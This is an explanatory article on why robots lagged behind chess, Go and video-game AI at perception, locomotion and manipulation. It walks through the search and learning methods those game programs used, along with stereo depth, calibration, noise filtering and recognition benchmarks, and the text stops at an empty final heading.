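# Why robots lagged behind game-playing AI at seeing, walking and handling objects, and how learning has narrowed the gap

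## What is the gap between game-playing machines and robots?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced much faster in games than in robotics. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in 2016. During the same decades, robots, which are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them, struggled to recognise a cup, cross a cluttered room or open a door. Researchers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s.

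Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo handled the pieces. When Deep Blue first played Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996, a human surrogate sat across the board from him, according to NPR's *Supercomputer beat human chess champ 30 years ago* (2026). A photograph from that game shows Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's principal designer, entering a move into the computer while Kasparov takes a pawn, so people both read the board and moved the pieces for the machine. Deep Blue won that game but lost the match 4–2. It won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in New York in May 1997, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, which is why both years are given as the date when a computer beat the champion.

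In the deciding game, Deep Blue's operator, Joe Hoane, was so nervous on the tenth move that he began to play the wrong bishop to a square it could not legally reach, according to *1997 Rematch* by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan. Chess players normally have to move a piece once they have touched it, but the match rules did not hold the operator to this because his slip was not the computer's fault. Nineteen years later in Seoul, Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, sat opposite Lee beside a monitor that displayed the program's choices. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* describes his job as physically placing the pieces. AlphaGo won four of the five games.

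Neither team had set out to build an arm, so the lack of one proves little by itself. The robots that people did try to build are better evidence.

### What Moravec and Minsky claimed

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance out of computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This reverses how most people would rank the difficulty of these tasks. Moravec was describing the machines of his day, and his evolutionary explanation for the pattern is a separate claim. His sentence does not mention handling objects, but later writers have extended the idea to include it. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) counts picking up a chess piece and making a peanut butter sandwich among the tasks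 that look easy but are not.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had made a related remark about people two years earlier in *The Society of Mind*. He held that consciousness comes into play mainly when the mind's other systems start to fail, so people notice simple mental processes that go badly more than complicated ones that work smoothly. He concluded that "we cannot trust our offhand judgments" about which of our abilities are simple.

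Minsky's statement could be true and Moravec's false, since people might misjudge their own skills even if a walking robot were easy to build. Testing Moravec's claim takes robots, and Minsky's, if right, explains why the result of the test was a surprise.

### Seeing, walking and handling objects, from 1979 to 2025

The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, is a fair example of robot vision and movement around 1979. A remote computer drove it through rooms full of obstacles, using only the camera images to detect them. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes the procedure in detail. At each stop, the camera slid along a track about half a metre long and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive patches in one picture, found them in the others, and used each patch's shift between pictures to compute its distance. It then planned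 a path well clear of everything it had located, drove the Cart about a metre along it, and repeated the process.

The Stanford Cart took ten to fifteen minutes to travel each metre. The computer spent roughly a third of that time capturing pictures, a third on basic image processing, and a third building the map, planning the route and making a graphical record of the run. A course of 20 metres, with three or four swerves, took about five hours. Two long indoor runs went almost perfectly, although a fading battery and a busy computer ended one of them just before the last gap. Other runs failed in ways that were odd by human standards. The program never missed a chair in front of the Cart, but it missed trees and rocks made of clean white cardboard about half the time, because their blank surfaces had no patches it could track. Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979* reports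 one blunder every few tens of metres and calls the system the state of the art of its time.

Progress on handling objects had been no faster. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had earlier set out to make a robot that could stack children's blocks. They and their students needed several years to write Move, See, Grasp and hundreds of other small programs, according to a passage by Minsky reproduced in *Examining the Society of Mind*. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape by vision alone, so the programmers had to supply knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

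In June 2015, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a public contest that tested robots on seeing, walking and handling objects together. The finals of its Robotics Challenge took place in California on a course modelled on a disaster site. The tasks included driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing steps. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 23 teams competed and each had an hour for eight tasks; 19 scored points, and 10 scored more than half of the points available.

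Most viewers remember the DARPA Robotics Challenge for its falls. One team had programmed its humanoid, Running Man, to walk a victory circle after finishing the course, but falls the day before had damaged its hip, and it lurched to one side and toppled, as Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* reported. The fullest account, *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues from a competing team, collected the teams' own explanations and reviewed the videos. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up. Small errors in seeing and handling also caused trouble. One robot fell coming off rough ground after its software misjudged the level of the floor by four centimetres. The Korean team KAIST, which won, had trouble because the drill bit at the contest was slightly longer than the one it had practised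 with. Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, described advanced rescue robots that could not cope with a doorknob.

These scenes are imperfect evidence of what the robots could do, because people were teleoperating them (controlling them from a distance) for much of the course, over a communications link that the organisers deliberately degraded. Atkeson and colleagues found that all of the top six teams made major operator errors, each of which led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay. The falls therefore overstate the robots' faults, but the scores also overstate their abilities, because the operators were responsible for much of the good performance. Teams had also made progress since the trials of December 2013, when only three of 16 passed the halfway mark, even though the rules were easier and the robots had safety tethers. *Don't be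 fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge* points out that the trials left few videos of falls because of these tethers.

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could use a key, turn a sock inside out and wash a greasy pan. Their average success rate across the company's set of household tasks was 52%.

### Basic concepts: a robot arm and a chess piece

Suppose a robot arm with a camera has to do Huang's or Hoane's job, picking up a knight and setting it down on another square. Roboticists call this manipulation, which means changing the position or shape of an object by touching it.

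The *state* is how things really are, including where the knight stands to the millimetre, whether it leans, how slippery its varnish is and how far each joint of the arm has turned. The arm's computer has only *observations*, which are partial and noisy sensor readings. A pawn may hide the base of the knight, for example, or a shadow may look like an edge. The distinction hardly matters for a chess program, because its operator types in the exact position. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team, in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, calls chess "a constrained problem where you know all the information".

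The Cart's one outdoor run shows how errors in a robot's estimate of its state can mislead it. At almost every step, the program underestimated how far the Cart had moved. When the camera saw an obstacle early in the run and again later, the program therefore mapped it twice, in different places, and eventually the map showed a blocked path where the real one was clear. Moravec restarted the program to clear the map, and the Cart then hit a cardboard obstacle that the restarted program had failed to detect.

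A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In recent robots it is usually a neural network, a large formula whose numbers come from training. The chess arm's policy might take in a camera image and the joint angles and output a small turn for each joint, many times a second.

The number of *degrees of freedom* is the number of independent ways a robot can move, roughly its number of joints. The gripper or hand at the end of the arm is the *end effector*. To grasp the knight, the arm must bring the gripper to the right position, which takes three numbers to specify, and the right orientation, which takes three more. An arm therefore needs at least six joints to reach any position at any angle, and working with only six is difficult in practice. In 2015, several teams used Atlas, a humanoid from the company Boston Dynamics, whose arms originally had six degrees of freedom.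 Atkeson and colleagues often had trouble finding any reasonable set of joint angles that would put the hand where they wanted it. Adding a seventh joint and including the rest of the body in the planning greatly eased the problem. The group's operators wanted to be able either to command single joints or to set a target for the end effector and let the software work out the angles.

An arm could photograph the board once, compute a path to the knight and follow it without looking again. This is *open-loop control*, and it fails if somebody nudges the table. Under *closed-loop control*, the arm keeps taking new observations as it moves and corrects its motion. The Cart ran a very slow closed loop, with one correction per metre. It needed these corrections because, even under good conditions, its program could predict the result of its motor commands only to within about 20%. A 20-metre route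 driven without them might have ended metres from the goal.

Engineers can write a policy by hand or train one. In *reinforcement learning*, the arm learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The reward might be one point if the knight ends up upright on the correct square and nothing otherwise, and training makes the actions that led to a point more likely. This method requires a way to score each attempt and a great many attempts. In *imitation learning*, a person demonstrates the task, often by teleoperating the arm, while the computer records each observation and the action that went with it. Training then adjusts the network until its actions come close to the recorded ones. This requires a person who can do the task with that particular robot's body.

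### Three senses of "behind"

Someone who says robots are behind at handling objects may mean that no robot has ever done a particular task, that robots do it but often fail, or that they do it too slowly or expensively to be useful. People switch between these meanings, and evidence against one often doesn't count against the others.

Physical Intelligence said that no earlier robotic system had demonstrated the tasks in its 2025 set. By the end of that December, its robot had done most of them at least once, which is enough to refute the claim that robots had never done them. The robot still had not managed an inside-out dress shirt, because its gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve. It also peeled an orange, but only with a tool, and the company did not count it.

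The 52% is the share of attempts that completed the whole task. The company also gives an average of 72% for task progress, which includes credit for partial completion, and confusing the two figures would make the robots seem much more dependable than they were. The chance of completing a task also falls as the number of steps grows. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* steps in a row succeed with probability *pⁿ*. A chess arm that moves a piece correctly 99% of the time would get through a game of 40 moves without a mishap with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so a person would need to step in during about one game in three. Each move of Moravec's Cart likewise had to be highly reliable for a sequence of twenty to have any chance of success. In chess, Deep Blue's win in 1996 showed only that a computer could beat the champion once, and it took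 a six-game match the following year to settle who was stronger.

Part of the gap is speed, which more computing power can improve without any new ability. On its best indoor runs, the Cart avoided nearly everything in its way but moved at about four metres an hour. Moravec expected new hardware and somewhat better algorithms to make its successor at least ten times as fast. Maintenance is harder to speed up. The Atlas that Atkeson and colleagues used in 2015 ran for hours, or at most days, between hardware failures, and they could not repair it themselves. They often worked with some part of the robot broken, and both of its electric forearms rarely worked at the same time.

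## What made chess and Go tractable for machines?

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position and chance plays no part. Every position therefore has a best move, and a computer could in principle find it by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. The number of continuations is roughly *bᵈ*, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a typical position and *d* is the number of moves in a game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives *b* as about 35 and *d* as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. This makes about 10¹²³ continuations for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. No computer can follow that many, so a program has to examine a tiny fraction of them and estimate how the rest would turn out.

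### Deep Blue: search ahead, then estimate

Minimax search rests on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Let *v*(*s*) be the result of the game from state *s* under perfect play, from the point of view of the player about to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the game is over, the rules give *v*(*s*) directly. Otherwise,

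*v*(*s*) = max over all legal moves *a* of −*v*(*f*(*s*, *a*)),

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the position after move *a*. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the player.

Chess programs apply this formula for a limited number of moves, then use an estimate in place of the true value. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, which in classical programs is a weighted sum of features that people chose. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation function in Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, whose design closely resembles Deep Blue's. The function adds up points for pieces, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, among other features. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so the program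 first plays out any pending captures and checks in a small extra search.

Alpha-beta pruning saves work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has established that a bishop move leaves it half a pawn ahead. It then considers a knight move, and the first reply it examines wins the knight. The program can drop the knight move without examining the other thirty or so replies, because this one already makes the knight move worse than the bishop move. How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With *b* legal moves per position and a search *d* moves deep, always trying the best move first would reduce the number of positions from *bᵈ* to about *b*^(*d*/2). Looking eight moves ahead in chess would then take a few million positions instead of two trillion. Much of a chess engine is therefore code for guessing which moves to try first.

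Deep Blue's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), attributed its victory to a combination of a chip built for chess search, many processors working in parallel, deeper search of selected lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. People supplied nearly all of the system's chess knowledge.

The same recipe worked for shogi, or Japanese chess, which has about 10⁷¹ possible states compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). A larger game therefore doesn't necessarily make the method fail. It did fail for Go, partly because of the number of legal moves but also because nobody could write the evaluation function. In chess, a program can judge a lot about who is ahead by counting the pieces. Go stones are all alike, and *Learning to Play* describes the game as so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked.

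### AlphaGo: learn where to look

AlphaGo used two neural networks to guide its search. The policy network assigned a probability to each legal move in a position, so the search could concentrate on a few plausible moves. The value network estimated who would win from a position, so the search could stop long before the end of the game.

Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network by imitation, on 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then improved it by *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program plays against copies of itself. The only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only by imitation.

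The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, and a network trained on whole human games memorised the results. Its error on new positions was 0.37, about twice its error on the training positions. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. This nearly closed the gap, with an error of 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on training positions. The team could discard the rest of each game because the program could easily play more.

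Monte Carlo tree search combines the networks. It builds a tree of positions through many *simulations*, each of which starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. The program adds that position, evaluates it, and passes the result back to every move on the path. To choose each move on the way down, it uses a rule that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give in this form: take the move *a* with the highest value of

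*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *s* is the position and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of earlier simulations that took move *a* from it. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average evaluation from those simulations, and *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability the network gave the move before any search. The sum over all legal moves *b* counts every simulation that has continued from *s*, and the constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The second half of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high network probability and few simulations so far.

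As an example, take a position with three legal moves after 25 simulations, with *c* = 1. The square root of 25 is 5.

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 5 / 20 = 0.15 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.3 × 5 / 6 = 0.25 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.1 × 5 / 2 = 0.25 | −0.05 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation goes through B. Suppose it finds a strong reply, and the program evaluates the new position at −0.45. B's average drops to (5 × 0.15 − 0.45) / 6 = 0.05 and its total to about 0.27, so the following simulation returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, here A, because a single extreme evaluation affects a move's visit count less than its average.

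Averaging over many positions also helps because neural networks' odd mistakes tend to cancel, as Silver and colleagues point out in the chess and shogi paper. Minimax tends to carry the largest mistake up to the top of the tree, where it decides the move. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. During that match, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It still needed a lot of hardware, with the distributed version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips.

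### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: no human games

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and saw no human games at all. It works because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, so the search can act as the network's teacher. The program plays a game against itself, searching before every move, and records how the visits were spread over the legal moves and who eventually won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

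(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π*ₐ* log *pₐ*,

plus a small penalty on large weights. In the first term, *z* is the actual result and *v* the result the network predicted. In the second, π*ₐ* is the probability the search gave to move *a*, based on its visits, and *pₐ* the probability the network gave it. A better network makes for a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. The hardware needed for play also fell, from 176 graphics chips for the program that beat Fan Hui to four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips designed for neural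 networks (DeepMind, 2017).

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each game.

| Program and game | Self-play games | Simulations per move | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 1,600 | about 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 1,600 | about 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 9 hours |
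| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 800 | 34 hours |

The AlphaZero figures come from the 2017 preprint, for which 5,000 TPUs generated the games and 64 newer ones trained the networks. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *Science* a year later, gives the same training times for chess and shogi but 13 days for Go, with 16 TPUs used for training. In that version, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It searched 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

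The chess training took nine hours only because it ran on 5,000 chips; a single chip would have needed about five years. People playing the same 44 million games on a wooden board, at an hour each and without a break, would have needed about 5,000 years.

### Six properties that the methods rely on

Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge AlphaGo Zero received in advance, to show how little it was given about Go. The list includes the grid shape of the board and the fact that a rotated position is equivalent to the original. The first item is perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search uses to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. A beginner can learn these rules in a few minutes, but they provide something that would be very valuable in robotics, an exact prediction of what every action will do.

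The algorithms use six properties of board games. The right-hand column shows which of these also hold in StarCraft II, a video game of war and economic management.

| Property | Where the board-game programs use it | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| The program knows the exact state | The search starts from the real position | No: players must scout to find the opponent's forces |
| The rules are a perfect, fast simulator | Every step down the tree, and every self-play game | Yes: the game is software |
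| Resets are free | Millions of games from the opening position | Yes |
| Moves are discrete and happen exactly as chosen | The tree has a finite number of branches, each leading to one position | Partly: about 10²⁶ choices at each step, with delays |
| The winner is beyond dispute | The reward in training | Yes |
| The program can compute while the game waits | 800 or 1,600 simulations per move | No: play continues in real time |

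Some properties that chess and Go share matter less than they seem to, even within board games. Backgammon has dice, so a move can lead to different positions, but programs reached superhuman strength at it long before AlphaGo. A simulator can handle this uncertainty just by rolling the dice with the right odds.

Time to compute during play helps a Go program greatly, but is not indispensable. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero's network play without any search, choosing whichever move it rated most probable. Its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. That was still close to the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European champion. The network had still needed the simulator in training, because it learned from searches.

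### What StarCraft and Dota showed

StarCraft II is a harder test because it lacks several of the properties that made chess and Go tractable. When DeepMind (2019) introduced its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, it listed difficulties that chess and Go do not have: hidden information, real-time play, early decisions that may not pay off for up to an hour, and no single best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, later described the program in full. AlphaStar's network takes in the observations so far and outputs the next command directly, without tree search. The command specifies whether to move, build or attack, with which units and where.

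AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, which was enough to place it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained by reinforcement learning in a league of programs that played one another. Ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the league included programs trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Each of the twelve programs in training used 32 TPUs for 44 days. The final AlphaStar played anonymously on the official online server, with limits on its reaction time and rate of action, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The rating came from 30 further games with each of the game's three races, which didn't test how AlphaStar would fare against people who played it repeatedly and looked for its weaknesses.

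Dota 2 is a team game with similar difficulties, in which five players on each side control one hero each. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, which played against the professional team OG and in public games online. It beat OG, then the world champions, in April 2019, but the match was limited to 17 of the game's more than a hundred heroes.

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months, by OpenAI's count. AlphaStar played far less, roughly 200 human years by Vinyals's estimate in an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*. The developers fit this much play into months by running many copies of the game at once.

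Machines reached top human level in StarCraft and Dota even though these games hide part of the state, run without pauses between moves and offer a large number of options. Like chess, both can be run entirely in software, so anyone with the program can copy it thousands of times, restart it at will and read off the winner. A clear result is not much help without the ability to copy and restart the task. It is easy to tell whether a robot arm has set a knight upright on the right square, but every attempt takes real time on a real arm. An exact, copyable simulator is therefore the most likely candidate for the property that matters most.

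Two games are a small sample, though, and both programs came from companies that could spend heavily on computing. AlphaStar also shows that a perfect simulator may not be enough. In a smaller experiment on a single map, Vinyals and colleagues trained a version without any human data. It reached 149 on a scale where a player that does nothing rates 0 and StarCraft II's own "very easy" computer opponent rates 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and the full method 1,540. The difficulty was exploration, because a program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse as soon as it starts building aircraft, and random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that would make aircraft worthwhile. Longer training might have narrowed the difference, but human examples plainly accounted for much of the program's strength.

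Vinyals and colleagues suggested that general learning methods that cope with StarCraft might also have a substantial effect on robotics, because robots too have to make real-time decisions among a vast number of possible actions with imperfect information. StarCraft does resemble robotics in these respects, which set it apart from chess. But like a chess program, AlphaStar could train in the same game it would later play against people, so whatever it learned about the effect of a command stayed true. Robots can train in simulators, but these only approximate the world in which the robots will work.

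StarCraft hides some information from players, but the game gave AlphaStar an accurate list of the visible units and their attributes. A robot has to work out from camera images what objects are in front of it and where they are, and it can get either wrong.

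## Why is it hard for a robot to see and feel, and how far has learning solved it?

A camera gives a robot a grid of numbers, each recording how much light reached one spot on a sensor. Computing these numbers from a known scene is routine. Every 3D video game does it, using the shapes, materials, lights and camera position it already has. A robot has to do the reverse and work out the scene from the picture. This is called an *inverse problem*, and it is hard because many different scenes give the same picture.

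### Many scenes, one picture

In a simple model of a camera, an object of height *h* at distance *z* appears *f*·*h*/*z* pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With *f* = 600, a knight 8 cm tall and 1 m away appears 48 pixels tall, and so does one 16 cm tall and 2 m away. You can't tell from the picture alone which knight it shows, though a person would assume that the chess set was the usual size.

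Brightness is ambiguous too. For a matt surface, the brightness of a pixel is roughly

*I* = ρ · *L* · cos θ,

where ρ is the fraction of light the surface reflects, *L* is the strength of the light and θ is the angle at which it arrives. With the light arriving head-on, a brightness of 0.4 could come from a white piece (ρ = 0.8) in half shade (*L* = 0.5) or a grey piece (ρ = 0.4) in full light (*L* = 1). The camera supplies one number and the scene has three unknowns. On a real board, a white square in shadow can easily be darker in the picture than a black square in sunlight.

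Shiny and transparent materials don't follow even this formula. The bright spot on a varnished knight is a reflection of the lamp, and it slides over the wood as the camera moves, so a program comparing two views may track the reflection instead of the knight. A drinking glass shows mostly what is behind it. Depth cameras, which shine infrared light on a scene to measure distance, often give the distance to the table behind a glass or no reading at all.

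The camera captures only part of the scene. The back of the knight is out of view, and the robot's fingers tend to cover the piece just before they close on it. Roboticists call this *partial observability*. The robot can only fill in the missing parts from what it has seen before or from what such objects are usually like.

### How far off the gripper ends up

Two cameras side by side remove the ambiguity between size and distance. A point in the scene appears at slightly different places in the two pictures, and the shift, called the disparity, is *d* = *f*·*b*/*z*, where *b* is the distance between the cameras. A program that finds the same point in both pictures can therefore compute *z* = *f*·*b*/*d*. If it misplaces the match by a small amount δ*d*, the error in depth is about

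δ*z* = *z*² · δ*d* / (*f* · *b*).

A typical small depth camera has a focal length *f* of 600 pixels and two cameras 5 cm apart. At 1 m the disparity is 30 pixels, and a half-pixel error in matching gives a depth error of 1² × 0.5 / (600 × 0.05) = 0.017 m, or about 17 mm. Because the depth error grows with the square of the distance, the same mismatch gives an error of 4 mm at half a metre and 67 mm at two metres.

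Moving the cameras further apart reduces the error in estimated distance. The half-metre track on Moravec's Stanford Cart gave it a baseline ten times as wide as the one in this example, so the same mismatch produced a tenth of the error. But a wider baseline also makes the two views differ more, so they are harder to match, and a half-metre track is too long to fit on a robot's wrist.

The robot must also convert what the camera measures into positions the arm can move to, which requires the camera's exact position and direction. Engineers *calibrate* these by showing the camera a printed pattern with the arm in many different positions. If the calibrated direction is wrong by 1°, perhaps because somebody has knocked the bracket, a target 0.7 m away appears about 12 mm from its true place (0.7 m × tan 1° ≈ 0.012 m).

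If the gripper opens to 40 mm and the knight is 32 mm wide where the fingers should close, a perfectly centred gripper has 4 mm to spare on each side. At 0.7 m, the stereo error is about 8 mm along the camera's line of sight and the calibration error is 12 mm across it, so the gripper arrives about 15 mm from where it should be. It would probably land on the knight or knock it over. The same errors would matter little to a robot that only had to avoid the chessboard.

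Mounting the camera on the wrist helps because both errors shrink as the hand approaches the target. At 10 cm, a 1° error shifts the target's estimated position by less than 2 mm. However, this approach requires closed-loop control, and the gripper may block the view in the last few centimetres.

### Combining noisy readings

Part of the error varies at random from one picture to the next. Light arrives in separate photons, and a pixel that collects 100 of them on average will vary by about 10, or 10%. A pixel that collects 10,000 varies by about 100, which is only 1%. Leaving the shutter open for longer therefore reduces the noise, but it blurs anything that moves. (Event cameras, which some table-tennis robots use, avoid most of the blur by reporting changes in brightness at each pixel.)

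A robot can reduce random error by combining readings. Suppose it estimates that the knight is 700 mm away, with a typical error of 4 mm, and a new reading gives 710 mm, with a typical error of 8 mm. The best combination weights each figure by one over its squared error. The weights are 1/16 and 1/64, or 80% and 20%, so the new estimate is 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 710 = 702 mm. Its typical error is 1/√(1/16 + 1/64) = 3.6 mm, which is smaller than the error of either figure alone.

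The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, repeats this calculation with every new reading. Between readings it predicts how the state has changed, for example from the commands sent to the motors, and increases the uncertainty to allow for errors in the prediction. If a pawn hides the knight for a few seconds, the filter keeps the last estimate and steadily increases its uncertainty.

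The method can't reduce an error that all the readings share. Averaging sixteen independent readings, each with an error of 8 mm, reduces the error to 2 mm, but if the camera is pointing 1° off, all sixteen readings are wrong in the same direction and so is their average. A filter also has to match each reading to the right object, or the robot may map one obstacle twice, as the Stanford Cart did.

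### Recognition, from the 1966 summer project to ImageNet

Before a robot can measure where the knight is, it has to find the knight in the picture. Researchers badly underestimated how hard this is. In July 1966, Seymour Papert wrote a plan for a Summer Vision Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which students would build a large part of a visual system in a few months. The program was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background in July, then more complicated objects, including tools and cups, in August.

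For most of the next 45 years, people designed by hand the *features* that programs looked for. A widely used method from 2005 divided a picture into small cells, counted how many edges in each cell ran in each direction, and passed the counts to a program that had learned from examples which patterns indicated an object such as a pedestrian. The program learned the patterns, but researchers had chosen in advance to use edge directions. This worked fairly well for upright pedestrians and much less well for cups, which have many shapes and can face any way.

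ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009, made it possible to learn the features as well. Its annual competition provided about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test picture, and its answer counted as an error if the correct one was not among them.

| Year | Winning method | Error |
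|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Neural network (AlexNet) | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Neural network (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Neural network (ResNet) | 3.6% |

The runner-up in 2012, which still used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had about 60 million adjustable numbers and trained for five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games. Its first layer slides small filters over the picture. Each filter responds to a simple pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Training determines all the filters, so nobody has to decide which patterns matter.

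*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, but have largely stopped since this breakthrough. The essay adds that the main ideas behind deep learning (neural networks with many layers) dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but that the breakthrough in vision came only after researchers started using graphics chips. ImageNet surely helped too, since a network of that size needs a great many labelled pictures.

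By 2015 the best networks were making fewer errors than people, but the human error rate comes from very few people. Andrej Karpathy, then a student at Stanford, practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. A second person labelled 258 and got 12% wrong. Many of the mistakes came from categories that most people never learn, since ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. The networks had therefore become better than a trained volunteer at naming the main object in a photograph, on a test that favoured remembering fine distinctions between categories.

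People had also chosen which photographs to take and put online, and such pictures tend to show an object from its usual side in its usual place. In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, for which they had people photograph household objects at odd angles and in unlikely rooms, such as a chair lying on its back. The performance of leading networks dropped by 40–45% on these pictures, which matters for a robot tidying a kitchen because it constantly meets objects lying on their sides. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web later recovered much of the loss.

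### What a robot needs besides a name

To pick up a chess knight, a robot must not only recognize it but also determine which pixels belong to it, how far away it is, and how it is turned. Researchers call these tasks segmentation, depth estimation and pose estimation. In all three, general models have begun to replace ones trained for a particular set of objects.

Meta's segmentation model SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "striped cup" and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. It reached 75–80% of human performance on a test with about 270,000 different phrases. A robot's owner can therefore name a new object instead of collecting and labelling pictures of it, but the robot will sometimes miss the object or outline the wrong one.

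Nvidia's FoundationStereo (2025) estimates depth by matching the pictures from two cameras. It learned to do this from a million pairs of computer-generated pictures, for which the exact depth is known, and it works on real scenes that were not in its training data. On a blank wall or a shiny pan, where older programs found nothing to match, it can use what it learned about how such surfaces usually look. Other models estimate depth from a single photograph. They have to infer the scale from familiar objects, so an unusually large chess set could still mislead them.

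Six numbers describe the position and orientation, or pose, of a rigid object, as they do for a gripper. FoundationPose, also from Nvidia, can estimate the pose of an object that was not in its training data, given a 3D model or a few reference pictures of it. It proposes many possible poses, renders how the object would look in each, and uses a network to compare the renderings with the camera picture. Rendering a picture from a scene is easy, and here it helps with the hard problem of working out the scene from a picture. Six numbers cannot describe a sock or a cable, because it has no fixed shape.

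Learning has supplied much of the knowledge about likely scenes that programmers used to write by hand, but it does not change the geometry of measuring depth. If a learned matcher is off by a tenth of a pixel instead of half a pixel, the depth error at 1 m in the earlier example falls from 17 mm to about 3 mm, but it still grows with the square of the distance. A crooked camera mount causes the same 12 mm error whichever network processes the pictures.

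### Where machine vision still fails

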